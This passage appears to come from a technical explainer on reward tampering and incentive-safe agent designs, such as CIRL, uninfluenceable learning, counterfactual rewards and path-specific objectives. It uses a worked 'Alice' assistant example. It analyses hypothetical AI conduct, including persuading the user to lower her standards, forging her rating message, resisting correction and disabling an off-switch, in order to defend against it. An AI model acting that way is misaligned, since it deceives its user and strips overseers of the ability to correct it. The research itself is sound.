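Both claims assume that the implemented reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. The assumption fails when other parties can read the function. For example, a supplier's negotiating program might inspect the assistant's code and offer discounts only to assistants that value keeping promises. The discount is a benefit by the assistant's present function, so the assistant has a reason to rewrite that function to qualify.

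Claim 2 also assumes that reward functions are *uninformative* about how the world will develop. If Alice's corrections reveal what she plans to do next week, a change-considering assistant might tamper with its program to see how she reacts. A change-ignoring assistant doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as though its later selves will not observe their reward functions.

The third assumption, which both claims need, is that rewards are *state-based*, meaning that the reward for a future step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on which reward function is installed then. Designers could easily break this assumption by adding a safeguard. If they add a penalty of 5 points for any day on which the scoring program differs from the original, then for the change-ignoring assistant, accepting Alice's correction scores 6 − 5 = 1, while dodging it still scores 5. The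 assistant therefore stays offline over lunch, because the penalty has restored the incentive that the design had removed. Everitt, Filan and colleagues advise against such penalties for a different reason. Some self-modifications are useful (they may make the agent faster, for example), and a rule that allows only the useful ones would be hard to write.

### A person is not a program

These assumptions suit a program on a computer that nobody else can read. If the reward function is Alice herself, all of them fail.

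Alice's standards affect what she does as well as how she rates, so she isn't private. Suppose she interrupts the assistant all day with questions about commas, and an hour of persuasion would make her stop. By this morning's standards, the quieter day might be worth 7 and the interrupted one 6. An assistant that scored both days by those standards would still persuade her, because changing her gets more correspondence done. She isn't uninformative either, since the assistant may learn something about the client, as well as about Alice's taste, from a draft she rejects. Her standards also need not be state-based. This morning's Alice may hate the thought of becoming careless and would then give a lower score to an evening in which she had, so breaking this assumption would protect her.

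A more basic obstacle is that, to compare plans, the agent must compute $R(s;\Theta_k)$ for a great many states that have not happened. A program can do that, but Alice cannot rate ten thousand imaginary evenings, and if the assistant describes them to her, it can choose the descriptions to its advantage. So "the current reward function" has to be a copy of her judgement, in practice a model trained on things she has said or done. The locating assumption then concerns whose outputs the designers trained the model on. The date of the copy fixes the baseline assumption, and whether Alice at that date is the right one to defer to is a separate question. The reading assumption is whatever turned her ratings into the model's scores.

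Any such model will contain errors, and the assistant will optimize for those too. Suppose the model is accurate about ordinary days but has learned to overrate polite letters. It gives 6 to a day of useful work and 9 to a day spent writing to everyone in Alice's address book, which Alice would give a 1. The assistant writes the letters, without having tampered with the model or tried to influence Alice.

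More training examples are only a partial fix. Demski's bridge-building system might use a learned classifier to recognize successful bridges on camera. The system could then satisfy the classifier by playing a video in front of the lens. Its designers can add examples in which someone puts a television there and label them as failures. But they cannot anticipate every trick, particularly if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed. A frozen copy of Alice has the same weakness. The better the assistant gets at searching for high-scoring days, the more likely it is to find one that the copy misjudges.

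The 2016 paper concedes that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation" if the original function is bad.

The variant determines what happens to the errors afterwards. A change-considering assistant protects them from correction. It may even resist learning, because if its reward function changes as it gathers evidence about what Alice wants, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. This seems to conflict with a result in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which distinguishes uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about one's own values and proves that acting on one's current values can be strictly dominated by refining them first. The difference is presumably that refinement benefits an agent that regards the new values as a better account of what it wanted all along, while a change-considering agent regards them as different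 values that its successor will pursue at its expense.

A change-ignoring assistant lets Alice repair the copy but does nothing to prepare for the repair. If the present copy assigns no value to paper originals, the assistant may shred them today, even though a correction tomorrow would have made them valuable. It could have predicted the correction, but it ignores future corrections when it plans.

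Scoring the future with the present reward function does not protect Alice either. Claim 3 removes one motive for changing her, that of getting a more generous reward function later. Suppose the assistant can handle her correspondence in two ways, and one gradually lowers her standards by sending her a hundred sloppy drafts to sign. If that way is a little quicker and the copy scores only the correspondence, the assistant will choose it. If somebody else is lowering her standards, the assistant has no reason to intervene. If the designers refresh the copy every month from her latest ratings, her lowered standards carry over into the next reward function, though the assistant never aimed at that.

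The copy could also score Alice's condition, since she is part of the state of the world. It would then have to distinguish harmful changes in her from harmless ones.

### Demski's easy and hard problems

Demski described this difficulty in two posts titled *Stable Pointers to Value*, from 2017 and 2018. He uses *wireheading* for an agent's pursuit of its reward signal instead of the thing the signal was supposed to track. The term comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Observation-utility agents solve what he calls the *easy problem of wireheading*, which is that an agent that predicts and maximizes reward has an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward.

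Designers who keep the standard objective can penalize each kind of tampering they think of, but they will keep finding new kinds. If the agent instead evaluates plans with its present reward function, they don't need those penalties.

The *hard problem* appears when the function has to refer to a person. Somebody must define "how much the human likes the plan", and Demski observes that the result is usually manipulable, often to the point of wireheading. Alice's case shows why freezing the function is not enough. Designers might install any of the three functions below this morning. In each case, the assistant evaluates the evening with its current function, which nobody alters during the day.

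| What the assistant does | Function: a perfect copy of Alice's judgement this morning | Function: what Alice thinks of the day this evening | Function: the number in this evening's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Persuades her to lower her standards | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Forges a message from her account | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Changes her mind by an honest argument | 2 | 10 | 10 |

All three assistants are current-reward-function optimizers, but only the first no longer gains from persuasion. The second function is fixed, but it refers to something that can change. An assistant using it has no incentive to replace the rule "what Alice thinks this evening", but it has a strong incentive to change what Alice thinks. The third function also leaves an incentive for forgery. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note the same gap in the chess example, where their theorem shows that the agent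 will not alter its utility function but does not rule out that it alters the chessboard program to report a win. The first function avoids these problems only because the copy in the table is assumed to be perfect, and it gives the honest argument a score of 2.

Designers could build uncertainty about what Alice wants into the function, so that the assistant has a reason to keep learning from her. Dewey's *value learners* work this way. They can pursue a utility function that nobody has written down, provided the designers specify what counts as evidence about it. Demski counts such agents as observation-utility agents too, and thinks they can still run into the hard problem. The assistant might now gain by influencing the evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when an agent that learns its values has a motive to interfere with the learning, and constructs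 an "indifferent" agent that has none.

Another response is to stop asking the assistant to plan for overall approval. An *approval-directed* agent picks each action according to how much a human would approve of it, so the human, in effect, evaluates each choice as the agent makes it. Demski thinks this avoids the hard problem but creates two others. The agent needs a learned model of the human's evaluations, which someone has to trust, and it may lose out to systems that plan ahead.

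Readers of the second post disagreed about how far off a solution was. One was frustrated that even an AI with a good model of the world could learn the wrong category, and suggested that the approach might be nearly right and need only a better understanding of reference or more human-like concepts. Someone replied that they shared the intuition that it ought to work, but that such failures seem to require changing how the system gets feedback. Demski tentatively proposed such a change, in which people would judge the system's hypotheses as well as its behaviour, for instance by classifying made-up cases in worlds where nobody does any labelling. This would separate "a bridge" from "what humans labelled as a bridge", but people could do it only if the system could explain its hypotheses to them.

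Another exchange under the post was about whether a utility function is the right thing to extract from a person. The suggested alternative was a policy, "what a human would want you to do in a situation". John Wentworth, who took the name of *The Pointers Problem* from Demski's posts, likewise says the problem doesn't apply to AI that purely imitates humans, though he expects such AI to suffer from the shortcomings of the people it imitates.

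## Treating the human's preferences as a hidden fact to be learned

An assistant that treated its copy of Alice's judgement as a guess would have a reason to keep her paper invoices, because the copy might undervalue them. In *direct learning*, the agent's objective is the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ itself, which it never observes. Whatever Alice says or does is only evidence about $\Theta_*$.

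Everitt and colleagues model this by dropping the implemented reward function from the causal influence diagram. In its place they put a node $D_t$ for the data the user provides at each step, such as a rating, an order or a correction. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_*) \,\Big|\, \text{data so far}\Big]$$

A rating of 10 therefore adds nothing to the assistant's score. It only changes the assistant's estimate of what Alice wanted.

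No arrow leads into $\Theta_*$, so the agent cannot tamper with it, but it can still influence the data. Under the three assumptions of Claim 4, the only instrumental goal a direct learning agent may have for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. The data affect reward only through the agent's later choices, as in $A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, and misleading data would make those choices worse. In the rocks and diamonds world, a direct learner that trusts the user visits her as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds. If there were also an untrustworthy source, the agent would not update on that source's data.

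The assumptions are the same as for current-reward-function optimization, but applied to the data. Alice's messages must affect the world only through the assistant, they must carry no information about how the world will develop apart from what she wants, and rewards must not depend on the messages. The first assumption fails if her "yes" also goes to a client and commits her to a contract. The assistant might then have an incentive to get a "yes" to secure the contract, regardless of what the answer revealed about her.

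### A game in which only the human knows the score

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) present the best-known version of direct learning in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches someone act and infers the reward function that her behaviour maximizes. They find two flaws in using this method to give the robot its objective. First, a robot that watches people fetch coffee could end up trying to get coffee for itself, when its objective should be to maximize the human's reward. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot very little, because she never stops to show where the spare supplies are.

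Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the observer with a player in a cooperative game. At the start, the state of the world and a parameter $\theta$ are drawn from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$.

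In one of their examples, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she acted as though the robot did not exist, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot expecting this behaviour would estimate $\theta$ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1, and the robot takes her to be indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

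A person who knows that a robot is learning from her has a reason to act differently, and the robot has to allow for that when it interprets her actions. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve the game and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. The designer still has to supply a model of how the human behaves.

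### Why a Bayesian cannot expect to steer its own conclusion

Suppose the assistant is considering an action $a$, after which it will receive some message $d$ from Alice. Averaged over the messages it might receive, its later belief about what she wants equals its present one:

$$\sum_d P(d \mid a)\,P(\theta \mid d,a) \;=\; \sum_d P(\theta,d \mid a) \;=\; P(\theta \mid a) \;=\; P(\theta)$$

The first step is the definition of conditional probability, and the last holds because today's action cannot change the value $\Theta_*$ already had. The assistant can expect to become more certain about $\Theta_*$, but it cannot expect its confidence in any conclusion picked in advance to rise.

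In an invented example, the assistant thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Alice wants care and a 0.5 chance that she wants speed. If it simply asks, she replies "fast is fine" with probability 0.1 if she wants care and 0.9 if she wants speed. By Bayes' rule, that reply raises the probability of speed to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

and any other reply lowers it to 0.1. The assistant could instead spend the morning persuading her, which makes "fast is fine" 0.9 likely either way. If it knows this, the reply teaches it nothing and the probability stays at 0.5.

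Suppose fast work is worth 10 if Alice wants speed, careful work is worth 6 if she wants care, and the wrong kind of work is worth nothing. The assistant would do better if she turned out to want speed.

| What the assistant does | Chance of "fast is fine" | Probability of speed after that reply | Expected later probability of speed | Worth it expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7.2 |
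| Persuades, and allows for it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Persuades, and reads the reply as sincere | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 8.64 |

After asking, the assistant expects 9 from fast work if it gets the reply and 5.4 from careful work if it does not, for an average of 7.2. Persuasion destroys the information, so an assistant that accounts for this prefers to ask. The assistant in the bottom row prefers to persuade and expects 8.64, though Alice would get only 4.8 on average.

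That assistant is not a coherent Bayesian, because it uses one probability to forecast the reply and another to interpret it. But it would be easy to build. Its forecasts might come from a model trained on thousands of conversations that has learned the effects of persuasion, while its interpretation comes from a formula the designer wrote for sincere replies.

Using the designer's formula for both jobs would restore coherence and remove the assistant's motive to persuade Alice, because it would then believe that persuasion leaves the chance of the reply at 0.5. That belief would still be wrong, so if the assistant pressured Alice for some other reason, it would interpret her reply as if the pressure had had no effect.

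The derivation also makes the baseline assumption that $\Theta_*$ is settled before the assistant acts, so the objective stays the same if Alice's standards drop during the day. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences differ from round to round but has nature fix the whole sequence before play begins. It also proves that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they probably do for a person who talks to her assistant every day.

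### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, start from a more general object. For them, a learning process $\rho$ is any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the expected reward function it will end up with is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is *riggable*. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, through some fixed rule $\eta$, so that the history matters only as evidence about $\mu$:

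$$P(R \mid h,\rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

In one example, a child asks one of its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Becoming a banker gets a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor gets a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function. The class this rule belongs to depends on what the child believes about its parents.

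| The child's belief | The learning process is | Because |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent uncovers the same fact |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even with either parent, but the choice of parent can change the answer |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks its career by picking a parent |

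In the riggable case, the child asks its mother even if asking lowers its score by 1 point under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. It accepts a loss under every reward function it might adopt in order to adopt the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never does this.

They also trained agents on a small grid version, in which each step reduces the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor" and the agent had this information, the agent with the riggable process avoided asking. Its reward function stayed an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's until it asked, so it went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by that mixture and −0.1 by the doctor's reward function.

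Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its reward function is supposed to favour the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

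The two formalisms mostly describe the same facts but divide them differently. In direct learning, $\Theta_*$ is a hidden variable alongside the environment, while Armstrong and colleagues put the hidden facts into $\mu$ and use $\eta$ to turn them into a reward function. Direct learning with a coherent belief is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. The assistant in the bottom row of the earlier table is riggable, since persuasion moves its expected conclusion from 0.5 to 0.82. Everitt and colleagues explain "uninfluenceable" differently, as having an expected output that does not depend on the agent's actions. Armstrong and colleagues call this weaker property "unriggable".

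Even an uninfluenceable process can be incorrect. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions, and so the same optimal behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process on a large enough set of environments. This result must cover the chess agent that loses on purpose, so some uninfluenceable process would lead to the same behaviour. Uninfluenceability keeps the agent from choosing what it learns, but $\eta$ still has to be the right rule. They add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to work out a good deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

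### What the likelihood has to contain

In direct learning, most of that advance work goes into the *likelihood*, $P(D_{t+1} \mid \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$. This is the probability of each thing Alice might say or do, given what she wants, the situation and what the assistant has just done. A common choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes slip:

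$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, V_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, V_\theta(c'))}$$

Here $V_\theta(c)$ is the value of option $c$ to someone with preferences $\theta$, $C$ is the set of options she has, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the best one.

The left-hand side of the formula contains the locating assumption, which is that $c$ is Alice's choice. If the assistant writes "10" from her account and the program records it as her choice, the formula treats the forgery as evidence of what she wants. The rest of the formula is the reading assumption. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with, since such data need not look like anyone's rational choice.

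A better likelihood could weigh Alice's agreement by how it came about, which a frozen copy of her cannot do. If she checks with her tax office and then agrees that scans will do, her agreement is good evidence that she only ever wanted acceptable invoices. The assistant can then value scanning highly without treating her as a different person. If she gives in after a day of pressure, her agreement is very weak evidence of what she wants. But the designer has to write this distinction into the likelihood.

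The assistant cannot learn the likelihood (how probable each action is, given what a person wants) from experience, because it would need examples that pair what people want with what they do, and it never observes what they want. Alice's takeaway orders fit "likes takeaway and chooses well" and "would rather cook but is tired" equally well, however many evenings it watches. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designer must specify the likelihood, so designers who hoped to avoid describing Alice's values still have to describe her psychology.

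*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that there may be no hidden fact to learn. If some of Alice's values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them, then she has no true utility function, and uncertainty about which one she has doesn't cover that possibility. A direct learner restricted to complete utility functions would still settle on one. A natural reply is to enlarge the set of hypotheses, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) does by starting from a person with a single numerical utility and then relaxing that assumption. The inference still takes a model of the human as an input, however, and the paper's version of the game assumes that its parameters are common knowledge.

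### What happens when the model of the human is wrong

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about $C$, the options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. They simulated such errors in small grid worlds, and in most cases the robot's plan did not change. They also proved that errors in opposite directions cancel out on average under certain symmetry conditions. In the worst cases, though, the human's choice was the one her true preferences would rank last among the options the robot thought she had, so the robot inferred the opposite of those preferences.

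The model can also leave out something she cares about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that receives orders and may disobey them. With a correct model, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the human sometimes orders the wrong thing. But if its model lacks features that matter to her, it disobeys too often and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. Suppose Alice orders her assistant to use the courier that is middling on both speed and price, because she likes the driver. If the model contains only speed and price, no weighting of them makes that courier the best, so the assistant never follows the order. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robots in the paper's simulations more obedient.

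Milli and colleagues also proposed a check in which the robot obeys the first several orders and counts how often a simple estimate based on one order would have led it to do as told. If the count is low, the robot's model probably lacks something, and the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, a ten-order trial period helped when features were missing and did no later harm when none were. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot chooses its next question for the human using signs that the teaching has left something unexplained or underspecified.

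A wrong assumption about teaching can leave a person with no way to correct the robot. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks remain. One shape needs both at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Let $b$ be the robot's belief that the human wants the first shape. If she does, she puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the second shape and ignored the robot would do that half the time, so even if the robot thinks she never makes mistakes, its belief after seeing the move is only

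$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. A robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore build that shape whatever she does. If it instead assumes that she chose her move to inform it, the same move can make it certain of the right shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove this for a class of games in which the human loses nothing by signalling, and in the limit of a perfectly rational human. They acknowledge earlier doubts about robots that assume they are being taught, but use this two-shape task to argue that such robots respond more readily to people even when the assumption is inaccurate.

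### Corrections that the agent has no reason to follow

A direct learner follows a correction because it contains information about the human's preferences, so the learner ignores any correction it judges uninformative. Designers want this when a child presses the wrong button, but it is dangerous when the learner's own judgement needs correcting.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a single wrong sign. The unknown $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ and a safe one is worth 1, but one robot in ten has the wrong formula, $2 + 52\theta$. That robot prefers the risky action for either value of $\theta$, so nothing the human tells it about $\theta$ changes its choice, and it also ignores an instruction to shut down. The result is a loss of 50 points in 5 percent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which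 is more than the largest possible gain. The mistake is in the form of the reward function, not the likelihood, though Carey notes that a wrong prior could have the same effect. A hard-coded shutdown command makes the game worth playing again, until the robot finds a route that avoids the states in which the command works.

The favourable results depend on assumptions about the human and the robot. They come from the *off-switch game*, in which a robot can act, do nothing or let a human decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational. If she is not, a robot that is certain of what she wants will disable it. The paper assumes a prior that both sides know and concedes that this is unlikely in practice. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that suffice for a cooperative inverse reinforcement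 learning agent to shut down when it should. Two of them are that the human never asks for an unneeded shutdown and that the agent knows what she has observed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights a further condition from the original work on the game, that the robot cannot get the same information elsewhere. If it can, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining direct learning with change-ignoring planning. The agent would learn about $\Theta_*$ as usual but plan as if no one will change its learning process. If the inference went wrong, Alice could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. The combination would presumably share the weakness of change-ignoring agents, which let an intruder make the same replacement.

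### Getting the information by force

Under Claim 4, the agent still has a reason to make the data more informative, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. In the earlier example, asking Alice politely gives an expected worth of 7.2. If an interrogation revealed for certain whether she wanted speed or care, the expected worth would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The assistant will therefore interrogate her unless it expects her dislike of interrogation to reduce that worth by more than 0.8. Her dislike is also part of $\Theta_*$, so early on, whether the assistant holds back depends on how much weight its prior gives to that dislike.

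*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant may gain by interfering with what the human can see, to learn what she prefers. For instance, it might hide the prices in a list of couriers to learn how much Alice cares about speed. This incentive arises when the human chooses by immediate reward alone, and disappears if she plays the game optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences directly.

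## Scoring by the human as they would have been

A designer who uses direct learning has to write down how Alice's words depend on what she wants. With a *counterfactual reward function*, the assistant instead predicts what standards Alice would have had if it had followed some harmless policy all along. It then tries to do well by those standards in the real world.

### The reward function that would have been

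The designers choose a fixed policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, that nobody has optimized for reward and that should influence the reward function as little as possible. Let $\tilde{\Theta}_t$ be the implemented reward function that would have been in place at step $t$ if this policy had chosen every action. The agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde{\Theta}_t)$$

The states $S_t$ are the real ones, which the agent's own actions bring about. Only the reward function comes from the imagined history.

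Suppose the safe policy for Alice's assistant is to sort her post and send her no messages. Nobody would persuade her of anything under that policy, so she would have the same standards this evening as this morning, and by those standards a day of persuasion scores 2. So on most days the assistant gets the same scores as it would from a frozen copy of her morning judgement.

The scores differ from the frozen copy's if Alice's standards would have changed anyway. Suppose her tax office will call at noon to say it accepts scans. She would get that call under the safe policy too, so the assistant can spend the morning scanning invoices and expect a 10, while the frozen copy would give it a 2. But if the tax office never calls and the assistant tells her instead, the Alice of the imagined history doesn't find out, and scanning scores 2 however good the assistant's argument was.

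Everitt and colleagues draw this design as a *twin network*, a causal influence diagram with two copies of most nodes. The agent's real actions produce the states and the implemented reward functions in one copy, while $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ chooses the actions in the other, imagined copy. Each reward node takes its state from the real copy and its reward function from the imagined one. No arrow runs from the real actions into the imagined copy, so the agent cannot influence the reward function used to score it.

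The implemented reward function still matters as evidence, along the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. By Claim 5, if reward functions are private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about its counterfactual counterpart. Like a direct learner, the agent may therefore press Alice for information.

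To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the states and reward functions that would follow from it and infers from them what the user wants. It then works out which reward functions she would have installed under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ and uses those to score the predicted states. This can take a lot of computation.

In the rocks and diamonds world, Everitt and colleagues use a safe policy that walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user updates the reward function can predict that she would have corrected it, so the agent gathers diamonds. They reached this result by argument, without training an agent.

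The design has an advantage over direct learning because the agent can observe implemented reward functions and how users change them, whereas it never observes the intended reward function. If users would change implemented reward functions in the same way in the imagined history, the agent can learn the process from experience, and the designer does not have to specify a likelihood. The agent in the paper's pseudo-code still starts from a prior over intended reward functions, because what Alice would install depends on what she wants.

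### Leaving a delicate part out of the score

The same idea can protect things other than reward functions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the state *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Its main example is a person's political beliefs, which designers may be unable to rank or may have no right to rank. Another is the price of an asset, because deliberately moving it may be illegal market manipulation. The designers divide the state into a delicate part $Z$ and a robust part $S$, and the agent gets credit only for effects that do not run through $Z$.

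Separating effects in this way requires a hypothetical that combines parts of two courses of events. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online would affect test results directly and also by changing attendance. To isolate the effect of attendance, we can ask how students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been had the lecture been online.

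A *path-specific objective* uses the same kind of mixture to leave an effect out. Let $a$ be the action under consideration, $\bar{a}$ a default action, and $\pi$ the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. The agent replaces the total reward on the left with the one on the right:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,a} \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar{a}},\,a}$$

Here $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is the course the delicate part would have taken after the default action. The agent first forecasts $Z_{\bar{a}}$. It then simulates the rest of the world for each possible action, inserts the forecast wherever the simulation needs the delicate part, and picks the action with the highest total.

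Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make the forecast. The designers can simulate a default policy they trust, apply a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or assume that part keeps its present value. The forecast must not depend on the action being scored, or the incentive comes back.

Inserting the forecast has the same effect as deleting every arrow into $Z$ from the agent's actions or the robust state. No directed path then leads from the action through $Z$ to a utility node, so by the theorem in *Agent Incentives*, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

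Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs fit this pattern. If $Z$ is the reward function, holding it at its present value gives current-reward-function optimization, and simulating a default policy gives the counterfactual reward function. Their framework also allows the delicate part to affect the rest of the world, so it covers the case in which the assistant talks Alice out of her questions about commas to get more letters done. If her standards are delicate, the simulated Alice keeps asking those questions no matter what the assistant says to her, so any time it spends persuading her is wasted.

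### Which of Alice's arrows to cut

When the diagram separates Alice's judgement from the message that arrives from her account, the designers can protect either one. Suppose the default action is an ordinary day's work. The table shows how each day would score depending on what they protect.

| What the assistant does | Her judgement is delicate | The message is delicate | Her judgement is delicate, and the forgery arrow is cut |
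|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Persuades her to lower her standards | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Forges a message from her account | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Changes her mind by an honest argument | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Protecting her judgement removes the gain from persuasion, but the assistant can still get a 10 by forging the message. If the message is protected, forgery gains nothing, but the assistant also has no reason to work, because it can affect its reward only through the message and so gets a 6 whatever it does.

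The last column works because the general definition lets designers choose individual arrows as well as whole nodes. They can cut the arrow that goes directly from the assistant to the message and keep the one that runs through the work. This requires knowing that the message and Alice are different things. The honest argument still scores 2, because it changes her judgement just as persuasion does.

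### An ice cream and a recommender system

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two small simulations. In one, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10, which becomes −1 on a corrected score that subtracts 11 for pushing.

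An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its actions as if the person will stay on the path. The short way then looks worthless, so the agent takes the long one and gets 1 on both scores. Farquhar and colleagues also made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, so it occasionally pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. It averaged 1.43 on the ordinary score and 0.9 on the corrected one. They consider it a strength that the agent adapts to changes it did not aim for, but its objective gives it no reason to pull the person out.

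The other simulation came from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. Neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, a selection procedure replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, and changed the selection score accordingly.

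Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, users' preferences drifted less than with ordinary training, whichever way the forecast was made. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Preferences still drifted, but some drift occurred even with completely random recommendations, because these users come to like what they are shown. An earlier remedy, moving the networks between groups of users at every step, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the networks more accurate and accurate recommendations show people the same topics more often.

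### Changing someone without a reason to

Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world *stable* if influencing it unintentionally is unlikely to do harm. A puzzle box is stable but manipulable. Pressing the right spots opens it, but it stays shut if you fumble with it at random or use it as a mallet. Removing an agent's incentive to control something makes the agent safe only if that thing is stable. One harmful example can show that something isn't stable, but proving that it is seems hard. For example, the articles that most interest someone with a given outlook might also radicalize him, even if the agent choosing them isn't trying to change his outlook.

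Armstrong and Gorman (2021) criticize this family of designs in *Counterfactual control incentives*, but a comment under their post gives an example of what the designs do achieve. A website suggests five posts, one at a time, and a visitor leaves at the first one he doesn't click. He clicks each cat post with probability 0.5. He clicks the first panda post with probability 0.4, but if he does, he becomes so fond of pandas that he clicks every later panda post. Five cat posts therefore get about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so an ordinary system shows him pandas. A system that ignores changes in his opinions uses a probability of 0.4 for every panda post, calculates an average of about 0.66 clicks for the five, and shows him cats.

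The same system would still change his opinions even if every available post were about pandas. Similarly, neither design stops Alice's assistant from sending her quick, sloppy drafts that lower her standards, as long as the drafts score well enough.

An *impact measure* is a more direct way to prevent this. It penalizes the agent for any difference between the person's preferences and what they would have been under some baseline. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, object that such an agent has a reason to stop people from developing new interests. Alice's assistant might hide a letter from the tax office if she would not have read it under the baseline. With a path-specific objective, the assistant has no reason to hide the letter or to show it to her. For the same reason, Ward and colleagues add, path-specific objectives do not help with echo chambers,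 in which a system and its user keep reinforcing each other. Adding an impact measure might help, but would bring back some of the bad incentives.

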